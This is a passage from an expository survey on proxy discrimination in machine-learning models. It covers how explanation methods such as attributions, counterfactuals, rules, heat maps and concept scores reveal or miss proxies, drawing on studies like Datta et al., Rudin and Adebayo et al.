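When Datta and colleagues treated gender as the protected attribute in the same data, the repair algorithm left the suspect test in place. That test, "relationship ≤ 0.5", checked relationship status and was the first question in the tree. The algorithm replaced a test on years of education further down one branch, which lowered the influence of the relationship test and the association of the whole tree with gender. Every piece then passed the thresholds, but a reviewer who had rejected the relationship test would still find it at the top of the repaired tree. Datta and colleagues say that the ideal fix would have been to remove the gendered values from the relationship feature, and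 that they used the repair algorithm for demonstration.

In the contraception and student cases, the software flagged a longer expression, and the researchers then found a smaller piece inside it that accounted for most of its influence. The contraception model was meant to choose women for advertisements, using a 1987 Indonesian survey of 1,473 married women. Its flagged expression predicted that women under 31 with fewer than four children and less than the top level of education would not use contraception. The education condition alone was more closely associated with religion (Islam or not) than the full expression was, and had nearly as much influence.

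The student model used about 700 records from Portuguese schools to predict who might fail a class. The expression flagged as a proxy for drinking combined little study time with a father's below-average education. Study time alone was more influential than the combination and almost as strongly associated with drinking. Datta and colleagues accepted the use of study time because it obviously bears on grades, but noted that they might have been concerned if the father's education had been the proxy. A disparity figure could not have distinguished the two cases, because the model would flag drinkers more often than other students in both.

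The same point applies to the two credit-card advertising models, which were trained on a survey of roughly 10,000 US families, with health as the protected attribute. One contained an income test, which is clearly relevant to a credit decision. The other gave negative outcomes to people with more children, which is harder to defend. It is less clear whether using education as a proxy for religion is acceptable, because schooling might affect contraceptive use for reasons unrelated to religion, and the witness does not show whether it does.

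*Ricci v. DeStefano* concerned promotion exams taken by 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The fire department ranked candidates by exam score and, for n vacancies, considered the top n + 2. Too few minority candidates qualified, so it promoted nobody. Some of the test-takers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2009. Datta and colleagues wrote the department's rule as a tree with one branch for captains and one for lieutenants. The whole tree had an association of 0.044 with race, and the two branches had associations of 0.051 and 0.060.

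The branches score higher because no minority candidate met the lieutenant criterion and only three met the one for captain. (The paper's text has "non-minorities" here, but its reasoning requires minorities.) Everyone who met the lieutenant criterion was therefore non-minority. The two-way association is still low because failing to meet it revealed little about a candidate's race, but Sharma's peak measure would give this exam the maximum score of 1. The branches show a reviewer that each exam was more closely tied to race than the procedure as a whole. But the differences are small, they rest on 118 people, and the paper gives no margin of error. People also wrote the rule, so this is not an example of a learned proxy.

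The Japanese credit data come from 125 applicants in 1992, along with rules that an expert wrote to explain the decisions. One rule rejects women who are unemployed and unmarried, and the expert calls it "quite discriminatory" in a comment in the file. Datta and colleagues removed gender and trained a tree to see whether it would use a proxy for gender. The tree as a whole had an association of 0.005 with gender, and its first test, on joblessness, had 0.020. They suggest that a lender could excuse this test as a business necessity. That seems too quick, because if the recorded decisions followed the expert's rule, joblessness predicts rejection partly because the lender turned away jobless unmarried women in particular. The reviewer would learn this only from the expert's file, not from the witness "jobless ≤ 0.5".

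### Linear regression

Seven of these eight witnesses come from trained decision trees and the other from a rule written as a tree, and in a tree the pieces are easy to list. A linear model usually has too many subsets of terms to check. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, avoid listing them by allowing fractions of terms. Their models predict a number:

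Ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

A component P multiplies each term by its own fraction α between 0 and 1:

P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

A component can therefore contain all of one term, half of another and none of a third. There are now infinitely many candidates, but they form a continuous space, which an optimisation program can search without testing each one.

For numerical outputs, association becomes the squared correlation between P and the protected attribute, and influence becomes the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. Influence measures how much the output changes because swapping in another person's value nearly always changes a numerical output at least slightly.

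The search can be pictured by drawing each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The more positively correlated two variables are, the smaller the angle between their arrows. Components whose association with the protected attribute is at least epsilon have arrows inside a cone around the attribute's arrow or, for negative correlations, inside the opposite cone. The most influential of these components has the longest arrow.

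Finding the longest arrow exactly is not a convex problem, so a solver may return a shorter one. Yeom and colleagues therefore offer a second version that maximises the sum of the lengths of the component's parts instead of the length of the whole. This version is convex, so solvers handle it reliably. The sum is never smaller than the true length, so if it falls below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy. If it exceeds the threshold, the model may have a proxy or the result may be a false alarm. In their experiments, both versions ran in under a second.

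They also turn one kind of reviewer judgement into a rule. The reviewer names a single input, the exempt variable, that the model may use out of business necessity. A proxy is exempt if it stops being a proxy once that variable is removed and if its association with the protected attribute is not much higher than the variable's own. The second condition is there because a harmless-looking variable can combine with the exempt one to make a much stronger proxy than either alone.

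The first test concerned the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers had records for 290,085 people but not the model itself, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80 percent of the variation in the scores. The strongest component had an influence of 0.23 at an association of 0.02 with race, falling to 0.11 at 0.03, 0.04 at 0.04, and zero at 0.07. When they exempted gang membership, every remaining component had an association below 0.033.

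Yeom and colleagues conclude that the model has only weak proxies, and they attribute much of this proxy use to gang membership. Strictly, the conclusion applies to the imitation, which misses 20 percent of the variation in the original model's output, and the original could use a proxy that the imitation lacks. The exemption also assumes that the gang label is accurate. If police apply that label more readily to Black people, the exemption exempts the bias that a reviewer would want to see.

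The second test used a deliberately naive model that predicts the rate of violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 socioeconomic variables. The protected attribute was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. One component, made from 58 of the 90 variables, had an association of 0.85 with the protected attribute and an influence of 0.34. No single variable had an association above 0.73, so checking variables one at a time would have understated the problem. Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. It varied 14.5 times as much as the predictions did, because other terms in the model cancelled most of it. The same cancellation occurs in the masked retailer example, but here it was unplanned. Exempting any one variable made little difference,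 because others could take its place.

Anyone can form a view on "study time < 2", but it is much less clear how a reviewer would judge a sum of 58 socioeconomic statistics, most of them possibly included only in part. Yeom and colleagues say that "a cursory analysis" suggested the variables were not justifiable correlates of race, and they report no further analysis. Linear regression is among the simplest models in use, yet with 90 inputs it produced a witness that nobody could understand just by reading it.

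### Reasons for a single decision

A rejected applicant asks a narrower question than a reviewer does, because they want to know what settled their own case. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, answer it with abductive explanations, also known as minimal sufficient reasons. The method starts with all of the applicant's features and tries removing them one at a time. If someone who shares the remaining features could receive a different decision, the feature goes back in; otherwise it stays out. Once every feature has been tested, those that remain guarantee the decision whatever the others are, and dropping any of them would break that guarantee. Removing features in a different order can give a different reason, so one decision may have several.

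Under the usual definition, a decision is biased if changing only the protected attribute would change it. In that case every minimal reason includes the attribute. This test misses proxies, so Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, a set of constraints on which combinations of features exist among real people. A reason counts as a factor in proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected attribute but, given those constraints, everyone it applies to has the same value of the attribute. With a single exception, the reason no longer counts, whereas Datta and colleagues' epsilon allows exceptions.

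They also prove that, wherever a proxy exists, two models can treat all real people identically although only one of them is biased under the usual definition. The two models differ only in how they would treat a person who could not exist. A test that changes an applicant's sex and holds everything else fixed may create such a person. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for explaining individual decisions, includes a test of this type, which varies age, sex or race alone or in pairs. According to its description, the tool does not account for proxy variables.

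The worked example applies a single-layer neural network to a simplified version of a German credit dataset, in which every feature is a yes or a no. The model classifies Yahya, a male applicant, as a good credit risk. The minimal reason for this result has five parts: he is older than the median applicant, he is single, he wants to buy a car, and he has particular values for savings and for the length of his last loan. Gender isn't among them, and changing it would not change his result. But no single woman in this dataset borrows for a car, so the reason can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien classify the decision as biased.

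They then ask whether the decision was unfair, which they treat as a separate question. They call a decision fair if people of equal aptitude in the other group would get the same result. They construct a female counterpart with the same age, savings and loan-length values who is not single, find that the model also rates her a good risk, and conclude that the decision about Yahya was fair. This conclusion depends on an assumed mapping between women and men, and they offer no evidence that a woman who is not single is the right match for a single man buying a car. The background constraint is also shaky, because it is a pattern in one dataset and the paper's other example, an applicant called Hawa, is a single woman who wants to buy a car.

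Sonna and Grastien did not show these explanations to any applicants. Yahya's reason is accurate and short enough for a bank to print in a letter. But to see that it describes men, he would have to know that the bank's records contain no single women borrowing for cars, which he could not learn from the letter.

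## How feature reliance is shown to non-specialists

Explanation software shows people which features a model relied on in several standard formats: each feature's share of credit for the result, changes that would have altered the result, rules, similar past cases and plain sentences. Some of these formats identify a proxy more reliably than others, but none of them shows which protected attribute the proxy stands for.

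An invented lending model makes the formats easy to compare. It gives each applicant a score:

score = income − 1.5 × (women's college) + 0.5 × years employed

Income and years employed are on standardised scales, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The women's college feature is 1 for the 10 percent of applicants who attended one and 0 for everyone else. The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more. One applicant, who attended a women's college, has values of 0.8 for income and 0.4 for years employed. Her score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.5, so the lender declines her. An applicant with the same income and work history who had not attended a women's college would score 1 and get the loan.

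| Format | What the applicant might read | Names the college? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Average score −0.15. Income +0.8, years employed +0.2, women's college −1.35." | Yes |
| Counterfactual | "Had you attended another college, we would have approved you." | Yes |
| Counterfactual | "Had your income been 0.5 higher, we would have approved you." | No |
| Rule | "We decline women's college graduates whose income and years employed are both below 1." | Yes |
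| Similar past cases | "We also declined these three applicants, whose files resemble yours." | Only if the files list colleges |
| Plain sentence | "We declined you mainly because of your educational background." | Vaguely |

### Shares of credit

A feature attribution starts from the average score, which is −0.15 because a tenth of applicants lose 1.5 points. The applicant's score is 0.35 below the average, and the attribution divides that gap among her features. In a model that only adds terms together, each feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between her value and the average value. The college's share is −1.35, not −1.5, because the average already includes a tenth of the penalty.

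In most models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a feature has no single coefficient. Shapley values deal with this by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features can be filled in. For each order, the software starts with the average score, fills in the applicant's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected score.

Suppose a lender deducts one point only from women's college graduates who also rent their homes. A tenth of applicants are women's college graduates, and half of all applicants rent, regardless of college, so the average score is −0.05. For a graduate who rents, adding the college information first lowers the expected score by 0.45, and then adding the renting information lowers it by another 0.5. In the opposite order, renting lowers it by 0.05 and the college by 0.9. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley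 values of −0.675 for the college and −0.275 for renting. A reader could easily conclude that renting lowers every applicant's score by about a quarter of a point, although renters from other colleges lose no points.

With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations to consider, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Even that can be slow. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports that a common estimator took 54 seconds per prediction on one of the paper's models.

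Local linear approximation, or LIME, took 15 seconds in the same test. It runs the model on many variants of the applicant's file, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original, and reports the coefficients. For the lending model, LIME would recover the model's own coefficients, 1, −1.5 and 0.5. For a more complicated model, the coefficients hold only near this applicant. *ExplainReduce* (2025) describes a way to condense many such local explanations into a few simple models, which would suit a reviewer with thousands of decisions to consider.

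The choice of variants limits which features a local explanation can include. *ReasonX*, the explanation tool from 2026, also fitted simple models around individual cases, in the form of decision trees. Its variants changed only continuous features, such as working hours, and kept every categorical feature fixed. If a lender did the same here, every variant of the applicant would list a women's college, so the explanation would include income and years employed but never the college.

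### Changes that would have altered the result

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced the format to machine learning in 2017. Their method searches for a changed file x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model, y′ is the output she wanted and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalises a file that does not get the desired output, and λ sets how heavily. The second term penalises large changes to the file.

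Several counterfactuals are true of the declined applicant, and the distance measure d determines which one she sees. *ReasonX* counts a change of category as 1 and a change in a number as a fraction of that number's full range. On this scale, switching colleges is as large a change as going from the lowest income in the data to the highest. The income counterfactual is therefore the nearest, and an applicant who sees only that one will not learn that a different college would also have led to approval. The tool reduces this risk by giving the nearest change for each decision-tree branch that leads to approval, instead of only the nearest overall.

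Applicants usually want advice, so many tools let users exclude changes that nobody can make, such as a new birthplace. The applicant can't change where she went to college, so a lender that follows this practice will tell her to earn more. Proxies for race and sex are often fixed facts about a person's past, so tools that give advice tend to leave them out. A reviewer instead needs to hold income and years employed fixed and test whether changing the college alone would change the decision.

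### Rules, past cases and sentences

A rule gives conditions that lead to the decision. Any rule that holds without exception and covers this applicant must mention the college, because the lender approves people from other colleges with the same income and years employed. That makes an exact rule safer than a counterfactual for finding proxies. But many tools allow exceptions. *ReasonX* reports tests on census data in which rules from another tool, Anchors, matched the model's decision for an average of 89 to 93 percent of the people they covered. A rule that allows that many exceptions can omit a feature that affects only a tenth of applicants.

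*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that explanation by similar cases is familiar from medicine and law, where practitioners check a decision against earlier ones. A reader shown three declined applicants who all attended women's colleges could not tell which similarity mattered, because the applicants would also resemble one another in income and work history. Adding an approved applicant who had the same income but attended a different kind of college would show which one did. Past cases might also hint at the connection with gender if the files included first names. But if half of all applicants are women, three randomly chosen files will all belong to women one time in eight.

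A plain sentence is the easiest format to read, but also the easiest to make vague. "Educational background" is accurate, but it could mean a low grade or an unfinished degree. "Your income was too low for approval" is also defensible, since a higher income would have led to approval.

### The link to gender

Many readers would guess that a women's college indicates gender, but only because of its name. The name would not help them with a feature like the college default rate in the Earnest case, which the Massachusetts Attorney General linked to race.

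Suppose that half of the applicants are women, and that 20 percent of the women and none of the men attended a women's college. Every applicant who attended one is a woman, yet the two-way association between attendance and gender is only about 0.08. As in the firefighter case, the measure is low because knowing that an applicant did not attend gives little information about gender. An evenly split feature that agreed with gender 72 percent of the time would get the same score.

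The college's influence is also low, as it is for any feature that singles out few people. If income and years employed follow independent bell curves that are the same for all groups, the influence is about 0.07. But the effect on the graduates is severe. The lender approves 9 percent of them and 50 percent of everyone else. It approves 42 percent of women and 50 percent of men.

An auditor who set both thresholds at 0.1, the level of the marital status proxy that Datta and colleagues found, would therefore report nothing. Lowering epsilon to 0.05 would detect the association but also flag every evenly split feature that agrees with gender 69 percent of the time, giving the reviewer many more witnesses to read. Sharma's peak measure would give both the college and the lieutenants' exam the maximum score. For rare features like the college, an auditor needs a one-way measure as well as the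 two-way one, and a delta that accounts for how many people the feature singles out.

A lay reader needs neither score to understand the link between attending a women's college and gender. One sentence can show it: "Of every 100 applicants, 10 attended a women's college, and all 10 are women, as are 40 of the other 90." A lender can write this sentence only if it has data on gender, which many lenders lack or keep from the people who build models.

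With that data, one version of Shapley values would give some sign of the link. As the software fills in an applicant's features, it has to assume values for those it has not reached yet. It can draw these values from all applicants or only from applicants who share the features already filled in. Suppose the lender adds gender to the list of features but the model ignores it. Under the second option, gender gets a share of −0.075 and the college gets −1.275, because knowing that the applicant is a woman makes the penalty more likely. A reader would see gender in the chart, but the number is small, does not identify the college as the link, and wrongly suggests that the model received gender.

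### What a current tool prints

*ReasonX* is a good example of current practice because it combines rules, counterfactuals and conditions set by the user. It works on decision trees, including trees trained to imitate other models. In one demonstration, a hypothetical bank uses a model that predicts income from census data to assess credit applications. The rule given to a 19-year-old man was that capital gain of at most 5,119, education of at most 12.5 and age of at most 30.5 lead to a predicted income of $50,000 or less. A capital gain just above 5,119 would have reversed the prediction if his other features had stayed the same.

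The output is precise, and someone who knew the education codes could follow it. It does not show whether education or capital gain is associated with race or sex in the data. In the tool's bias test, on a tree five questions deep, changing sex alone reversed 12 percent of 1,000 predictions, and changing race alone reversed none. Because the test does not account for proxies, the tree may still use a proxy for race.

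The tool's creators also wrote an imaginary conversation to show how a future version might talk to a developer. The developer asks whether any sensitive attribute appears in the rules behind a credit denial, and the tool replies that none does. The same reply would be true of the women's college model, and it would probably reassure a reader who had never heard of proxies. The current version has a programming interface, and its creators list user studies as future work.

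### Images and text

These formats assume that each feature has a name. Image models receive thousands of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a reader, so software usually presents an attribution as a heat map laid over the picture. One method calculates, for each pixel, how much the score for a label would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch of the image at a time with a grey square and records how far the score falls. Either way, the areas with the largest effect appear in the brightest colours.

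A heat map shows a lay reader which pixels are important. This can be enough when the proxy occupies a separate part of the image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's body. A bright patch over that word would alert a lay reader to the problem. But if a hiring model scored photographs and the bright patch covered the face, the reader could not tell whether the model was using age, skin colour or a smile.

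A saliency map may not be specific to the label it is meant to explain. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Demonstrations usually include only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

For text, the software deletes words, singly or in random groups, and colours each remaining word according to how much deleting it changes the output. If an applicant's cover letter mentioned Smith College, the word "Smith" might be bright red. A reader who knew that Smith is a women's college would recognise the word as a proxy for gender, but another reader might think the model penalised a common surname. Highlighting is less useful when a model infers gender from dozens of slightly gendered words, because each gets only a faint colour.

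Concept scores come closest to supplying the link. The best-known method is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether a hiring network's rejections depend on gender, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as CVs written by women, and a comparison set, such as CVs written by men.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
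3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction that points from the comparison set towards the concept is the concept vector.
4. For each rejected applicant, calculate whether a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for rejection.
5. Report the share of rejected applicants for whom it would.

A score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly towards "woman" would make rejection more likely for 90 percent of rejected applicants. To rule out chance, analysts repeat the procedure with random sets of examples in place of the concept and check that the real score differs clearly from the random ones.

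The result uses a word that everybody understands, and that word can be the protected attribute itself. But the analyst must think of the concept in advance and find examples of it. If the women in the examples also tend to work in different occupations from the men, the vector will partly represent occupation. The score also counts how many applicants would move towards rejection and ignores how far, so 0.9 could reflect a large effect or a trivial one. And it leaves out which words in a CV the network uses to infer gender, so a developer would not know what to fix. (Whether these methods find proxies that researchers have planted is a separate question, which calls for experiments.)

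### Using a readable model instead

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. The main reason is that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 percent of people misdescribes the model for the other 10 percent.

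Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race "beyond its correlations with age and criminal history". This is a fair objection to treating the linear model as if it were COMPAS. However, a proxy for race would work through those same correlations, so the reply leaves open whether COMPAS uses one.

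As an alternative, Rudin offers a machine-learned list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that the model uses sex. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information.

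Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a "myth" for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the researchers gained far more by reading the models and correcting the data. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable ones.

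Recent comparisons support much of this argument, but interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven common models with seven generalised additive models, which learn a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability across 20 datasets. Eisenberg and colleagues tested more datasets and included newer opaque models. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions on their four collections of datasets.

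| Model | Type | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a neural network pretrained for tables | Opaque | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, a large set of decision trees | Opaque | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³, their own model | Partly readable | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | Readable | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
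| Logistic regression | Readable | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The additive model was within 2 points of CatBoost on every collection, but 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the pretrained network. Logistic regression, one of the simple models that Rudin describes as competitive, was 6 to 11 points behind the network. The test is limited evidence about lending because no model trained on more than 1,600 rows, far fewer than a large lender has, and nobody reworked the data after reading a model, the step from which Rudin expects readable models to gain most.

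Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.70 and the best opaque model scored 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36 and the best opaque model scored 0.97. A single decision tree reached 0.93 on the second dataset, so the problem there was the choice of readable model. That choice is hard to make in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions. It also found that methods designed to keep models small took much longer to train. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) says that lenders do face a trade-off. The weaker of Rudin's two proposals would show how large it is for each lender.

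Another reply to Rudin is that a model can be hard to read in practice even when its form is readable. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough. The crime model that Yeom and colleagues examined is a plain sum, but with 90 variables it is too long to read easily.

TICL³ has a less obvious gap. It fits one linear model to everyone, then uses the pretrained network to choose up to 400 similar past cases for each applicant and fits a linear correction to those. The resulting coefficients explain the score exactly, but not how the network chose the cases. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero may still have affected that choice. If the network chose only women's college graduates as similar to our applicant, the correction could not separate the effect of the college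 from the effects of anything else those graduates shared. Any extra penalty would be included in her baseline score, so she would not see it as a contribution from the college.

Even when a model is short and fully readable, readers cannot tell from the model alone which features are proxies. *Explainability* praises the five-line rearrest scorecard because anyone can see that it uses neither race "nor any obvious correlated attribute". But the scorecard uses age and prior arrests. Rudin, who presents the same scorecard, reports that age and criminal history were correlated with race in every dataset Rudin's group had.

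## Tests on deep networks where the proxy is known

Datta and colleagues could list and test every piece of a decision tree, but a deep neural network has too many pieces for this, and a proxy need not fit inside any one of them. Researchers instead measure which parts of a network matter most, then work out what those parts respond to. To check these explanations, they train networks on data containing a signal they planted, so that they know beforehand what the network relies on.

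### Concepts without a fixed place

Each condition in a decision tree tests a named feature, such as study time. An image network receives only pixels, about 50,000 for a 224 by 224 picture, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words. A concept like "attended a women's college" has no fixed place among these inputs, so the network has to build it up across layers. It may spread the concept over many units, which are the numbers each layer computes, and one unit may help represent several concepts.

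Suppose an X-ray network has learned to detect the patient's race, R, and which of two scanners took the picture, S. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two are unrelated. One unit computes R + S and another computes R − S. Each unit equals 0 half the time, and race can't be inferred from a 0, so each unit's association with race is only 0.25. But the two units add up to 2R, whose association with race is 1. An auditor who tested the units one by one would see two weak proxies instead of a perfect one. Switching off either unit would leave some information about race in the other and also remove information about the scanner. A layer of 4,096 units has more than 8 million pairs, and a real proxy may combine hundreds of units in unequal amounts.

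### The most influential units

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, offered a first answer. The team included Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson, who had led the 2017 work on proxy use. Their method has five steps:

1. Cut the network at one layer. The part before the cut, h, turns an image x into that layer's activations z, and the part after it, g, turns z into the output.
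2. Choose an output to explain. This can be the score for "sports car", or the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible".
3. Choose a population of images, such as all sports cars.
4. For each unit, calculate how fast the output would rise if the unit's activation rose slightly, and average this over the population.
5. Take the units with the highest averages and highlight the pixels that affect them most.

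The influence of unit j is the average of ∂g/∂zⱼ over the population. If the population is a single image, the influence explains one decision. For a larger population, it shows what the decisions have in common, which is what a reviewer needs.

The researchers tried this on VGG16, a network that classifies photographs by the objects in them. They switched off units in order of influence and measured how the score for the correct class fell. Ranking the units once for a whole class worked almost as well as ranking them separately for each photograph. The gap was larger for pixels, because the same object occupies different pixels in different photographs.

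They then kept only the most influential units in a layer of 4,096 and used them as a detector for one class. The whole network had recognised 14 percent of the chainsaws, while the reduced one recognised 71 percent, with no false alarms. Keeping the most active units instead produced a detector that recognised 21 percent. The best detectors used less than a quarter of the layer, and as little as 1 percent of it could match the original network. A unit can evidently be very active without contributing to the output, so an auditor who looks only for units that respond to race may find some that do not affect the decision.

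To explain why the network scored "sports car" above "convertible", the method picked out a unit that responded to the top of the car. The unit is a readable witness for this choice, but a car roof is a localized feature with a name, and the researchers judged the match by their own understanding of cars. They did not measure the unit's association with anything or look for a protected attribute.

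The averaging in step 4 can also miss proxy use that the 2017 influence measure detects. If a network had learned the masked retailer's rule, a unit for "bought vitamins or lotion" would raise the advertising score for highly engaged customers and lower it for the rest. Over all customers, these effects would average to zero. The 2017 measure gives the same purchase test an influence of 0.5, because it counts changes in either direction. An auditor could avoid the problem by restricting the population to highly engaged customers, but would have to know that engagement mattered.

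### Tags, stripes and blur

Nobody knew for certain what VGG16 relied on, so nobody could check whether its explanations were right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding a known signal to the training images of one class. They trained networks on three tasks: judging bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. The signal was unrelated to the task and was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. None of these signals stands in for a protected attribute, but an auditor looking for a proxy also has to find a stand-in that the network uses.

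To confirm that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the marked class. A network counted as reliant if more than 85 percent of the images moved. For control networks, the share had to stay below 10 percent for every signal. The check resembles the 2017 influence measure, since both replace one component and record whether the output changes.

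They first tested four kinds of heat map, all based on how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. The table shows how closely the maps for hand X-rays matched an ideal map that highlights only the signal. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Heat map | Tag present, network relies on it | Tag present, network ignores it | Blur present, network relies on it |
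|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also highlighted it, only somewhat less, when the network did not. In the dog pictures, the plain gradient map matched the tag better for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore poor evidence that the tag matters. The maps were of little use for the blur. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, on what looks from its label like the same comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

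All these figures are for a reader who has an image containing the signal and knows where to look. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag will probably inspect ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of reliant and control networks on such images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their numbers are less clear, because for three of the four methods the similarity on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has one network and no control to compare it with, and a difference between maps does not identify the fault.

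When the researchers tested for the tag, stripes and blur by name, concept scores (TCAV) revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The scores raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of reliant and control networks were statistically indistinguishable. Software can avoid the need to name a concept by cutting images into segments and proposing each segment as a concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the images the researchers tried, and did not work for stripes or blur.

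Another method ranks the training images by their influence on a given prediction. If the reader starts from a tagged image, tagged images fill the top of the list, but the method can mislead a reader who does not think to start there. Networks that relied on a planted signal scored higher than the controls on a common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image.

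Adebayo and colleagues also showed the dog-breed networks to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned only some of them that the network might rely on an irrelevant signal. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
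|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation worked without a warning, because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. This standard is strict, since participants who saw heat maps or concept scores without a warning did rate the reliant network a point lower than the normal one. But participants who got a warning and no explanation rated the reliant network a point higher, so a one-point difference may mean little. Only participants who got both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the reliant network.

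*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing how well every type of explanation reveals them.

### Newer planted signals

Later tests vary the strength of the signal. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the corner of some training pictures of dogs, then put the same square on test pictures of ships. The network misclassified more ships when a larger share of the dog pictures had the square. The method being tested traces each error to regions of the training pictures, and should highlight the square. It could identify the cause of an error more directly than a ranked list of whole images. But the researchers chose the ships with squares as their test pictures, and an auditor who did not suspect the square would have no reason to choose those pictures.

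*Hide and Seek* (2026) comes closer to helping auditors detect an unknown signal. It reports training networks at eleven levels of a planted shortcut, from 0 to 100 percent, and scoring how much they relied on ordinary concepts. The scores tracked the shortcut's growing role, with a correlation of 0.85 on photographs of faces and 0.82 on everyday scenes. None of the three variants of a rival method did so reliably on both. An auditor could use a change in these scores to detect that a network relies on something else, without having to name it. However, the test compared eleven networks with one another, and an auditor with only one would need to know what scores ordinary concepts normally receive.

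For text, *UNMASK* (2026) starts with real examples where a cue points to the wrong answer. Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring model treats any mention of a women's college as a reason to reject. The auditor would collect applications that mention one and deserve acceptance, and check whether the model rejects them more often than it rejects applications without the mention. Only cues flagged by this quick statistical screen go on to a causal test with rewritten texts. The screen needs correct answers, which are not always available. In the Japanese credit data, for example, the recorded decisions may have followed a discriminatory rule.

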